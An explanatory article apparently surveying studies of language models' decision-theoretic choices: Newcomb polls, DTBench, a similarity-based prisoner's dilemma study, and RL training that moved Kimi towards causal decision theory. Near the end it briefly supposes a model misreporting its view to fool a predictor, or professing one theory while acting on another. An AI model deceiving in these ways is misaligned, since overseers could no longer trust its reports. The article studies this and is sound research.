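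Someone else ran a similar poll in early 2026 with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4, and all of them again chose one box. The questioner then cut the possible prize in the closed box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, under EDT, while two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. Under EDT, taking both boxes is therefore better unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

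Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. Claude still took one box, but it assumed that the predictor was almost perfect, in which case EDT also favors one box, by about a dollar. Grok, like DeepSeek, calculated values of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, but it still took one. A model that calculates EDT's answer and then does the opposite is not following EDT, even if it gives EDT's answer to the usual version of the problem. It may have learned to answer "one box" to questions that look like Newcomb's problem.

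The questioner also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models chose to smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT, but they also fit EDT with the tickle defence, so we can't tell from these answers which theory the models were using, if any.

A thesis from the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), is more systematic. A program generated its 64 problems by varying the problem type, theme, payoffs and other details. Fifteen models answered each problem six times, giving 5,760 responses in total. On average, the responses supported EDT 84% of the time.

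But the models answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly, and only 48.7% of those about CDT. This makes the preference harder to interpret, because a model that can't work out what CDT recommends may choose EDT's answer without having compared the theories. Fable 5 scored 98% on DTBench, so the best models no longer have this difficulty, at least with DTBench's questions.

### Do models cooperate with models like themselves?

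Kundu and colleagues studied models' choices in games rather than their opinions about decision theories. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They collected ten responses for each decision. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

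When given a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B each reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven out of ten responses at 80% similarity but went back to never cooperating above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

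A switch at around 60% to 80% makes sense if a model treats the score s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. The exact threshold then depends on what the model expects the other player to do when it doesn't copy the model's choice. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the other player defects whenever it doesn't copy, cooperating is worth s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1) = 2s − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If the other player instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't copy, s has to be above 75%, the same threshold as for an EDT agent facing an imperfect copy. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in models' written reasoning, the first much more often.

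That reasoning also suggests that the models weren't cooperating out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model search it for 17 kinds of justification. Getting the best result for oneself was a common justification in all the models and at all levels of similarity, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. The argument that players who reason alike will choose alike, which the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, became more common as the similarity score rose and appeared in up to 96% of responses.

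However, some models cooperated when they had no good reason to. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models whether the score came from decisions in similar games or from comparing random coin tosses. A high score is evidence about what the other player will do only in the first case, so EDT doesn't recommend cooperating because of a coin-toss score. Yet Gemini and Claude cooperated in both cases. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that the random scores meant nothing, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. These models seem to have responded more to the word "similar" than to the evidence behind it.

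Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to several benchmarks and had the models play each other. Scores from moral dilemmas and a personality test were high, and the players achieved about 72% of the gains available from full cooperation. Scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were much lower, and the players almost always defected. When a model judged the similarity itself from another model's answers and explanations, it usually gave a high score, even on the exam. So two models might cooperate or defect depending only on who measures their similarity and how.

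### Rewarding a model for beating its copies

Unlike these studies, the experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* changed a model's views. It did so by training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Bell and colleagues had proved that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, which in this game means defecting. The experiment tested whether a language model trained this way would also start to endorse CDT.

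They wrote 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, Kimi runs a stall at a fair, and another instance of Kimi, reading the same sheet, runs a rival stall. Each must decide whether to hold its price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). The payoffs were the same as earlier, except that some versions raised the reward for defecting alone from 2 to 10. None of the versions used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

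At each step of training, Kimi produced 16 responses to each of the 32 prompts. The experimenters scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15 responses to the same prompt. They then made responses that scored above the average for their prompt more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. Training lasted 70 steps and adjusted only a relatively small set of parameters added to the model.

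We can work out what this rewards. If a share c of a large group cooperates, each response in effect faces a copy that cooperates with probability c. As before, cooperating then scores 2c − 1 and defecting scores 2c. The group's average is

c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c.

| Share cooperating | Cooperators score | Defectors score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
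| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Cooperators always score 1 − c below the average, and defectors score c above it. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though the average score falls as the share of cooperators falls. A group of 16 works in much the same way. If eight cooperate, each cooperator scores a total of 7 × 1 − 8 × 1 = −1 against the other 15, while each defector scores 8 × 2 = 16. If every response in a group makes the same choice, they all get the same score and the group has no effect on training.

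One reader of the experiment compared this to brain damage, since training is supposed to increase reward. Defenders of the method replied that it improves a policy against fixed opponents. A model that always defected would average 1.8 against the version that cooperates 90% of the time, while that version averages 0.9 against itself. The reward falls because the opponents are copies of the model, so they change with it. The ordinary policy-gradient learner in Newcomb's problem has the same fault.

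When asked to name the correct decision theory in a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi chose CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, the probability of a shift at least this lopsided towards CDT would have been about 1 in 190,000. The net shift of 22 answers was about 32% of those that had agreed only with EDT before training.

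Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, 8 involved several parties, 7 involved a predictor, 3 involved prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 3 involved a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating but risk losing out if others don't. Only the remaining 3 were abstract, as were both answers that moved towards EDT. The DTBench results therefore mainly show that the training carried over to other decision problems. The evidence that the training changed Kimi's general view of decision theory comes mostly from the direct question.

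The training barely affected how well Kimi understood the theories. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, a small decline that was hard to distinguish from noise. A short course of rewards made Kimi favour CDT more without giving it any new argument, and different rewards could presumably have pushed it the other way. This is a further reason not to treat models' attitudes as evidence for EDT.

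It isn't even clear that EDT forbids the behaviour that the experimenters rewarded. Two runs of Kimi have the same probability of cooperating, but each draws its choice separately. If Kimi already knew that probability, EDT would recommend defecting, as it does with a predictor who knows only the policy. Now suppose that Kimi considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that its copy cooperates is then 2/3 if Kimi cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT still recommends defecting. It recommends cooperating only if Kimi is fairly sure that its probability is close to 0 or 1, without knowing which.

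One reader who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT should also recommend defection here. The reader suggested that Kimi moved towards CDT anyway because CDT offers the most direct argument for defecting and people strongly associate it with defection. On this account, Kimi learned to defect and then became more favourable to the theory most often used in its training text to justify defecting.

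The experimenters stress that they have shown only that such an effect is possible. They simplified the environment and made choices that would reveal the effect with as little effort as possible. Companies are very unlikely to train their models on such an obvious copy of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more realistic training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although there may also be far more of that training. Further training towards the attitudes a company wants might easily override the effect. The experimenters don't have a good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice. They suggest that one team try to produce it in realistic conditions while another looks for ways to prevent it.

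A company could also give each copy on a team the team's combined score. Cooperating adds 1 to that total whatever the other copy does, so even a CDT agent would cooperate if it wanted a high combined score. Meyer and colleagues' robots learned to cooperate this way. The experimenters think companies probably do this when they train a model to work with copies of itself. One reader expected such training to push models towards EDT or FDT, by the same process that pushed Kimi towards CDT. Another thought a model might only learn to ask what its developer would want, which wouldn't lead it to consider correlations with agents unconnected to its developer. No one has tested either prediction.

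### What a model says and what it does

A trained model's dispositions are evidence about its training text and the behaviour that earned rewards. They also help engineers predict how the model will behave in situations like those in the tests. They aren't good evidence about which theory is the correct criterion of rational choice, unless we have independent reason to think that the text and rewards favoured correct answers. For example, a rater who sees only which boxes a model chose can train it towards whichever theory the rater already accepts.

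A model's stated view can be an unreliable guide even to the model itself. Experimenters asked Kimi 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. It never said yes before training, but said yes 18 times afterwards. They then asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game. Kimi said no all 20 times, as it had before training, and in its written reasoning it came to agree with LessWrong that cooperation is rational. So the same model endorsed opposite views depending on whether the question mentioned a group that holds one of them.

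Some readers doubted that a model has a single view to report, because it has learned from people who favour different theories and its answer may depend on the prompt. A model that cared only about its winnings would also have a reason to misreport its view. If a predictor relied on what the model said, the model would win the most by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. Nobody has shown that models do this.

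The theory of reinforcement learning also makes the trend in stated attitudes puzzling. If ordinary rewards push models towards the acts that CDT recommends, and this affects what they say, models with more training should endorse CDT more. But the most capable models endorse it less. One reader concluded that either companies' training doesn't reward those acts, or models are learning to act on one theory while professing another. One of DTBench's developers favours the first explanation, and thinks that companies don't yet do much training that rewards those acts.

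To find out, researchers would need to test models' choices as well as their opinions, using problems where the choice affects whether the model completes a task or how much reward it gets. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because the researchers can play the predictor. They can run the model 100 times on the same problem and fill the closed box according to how often it takes only that box. But they have to decide whether the predictor knows only how likely the model is to do so or also foresees the choice itself, because EDT can recommend different choices in the two cases.
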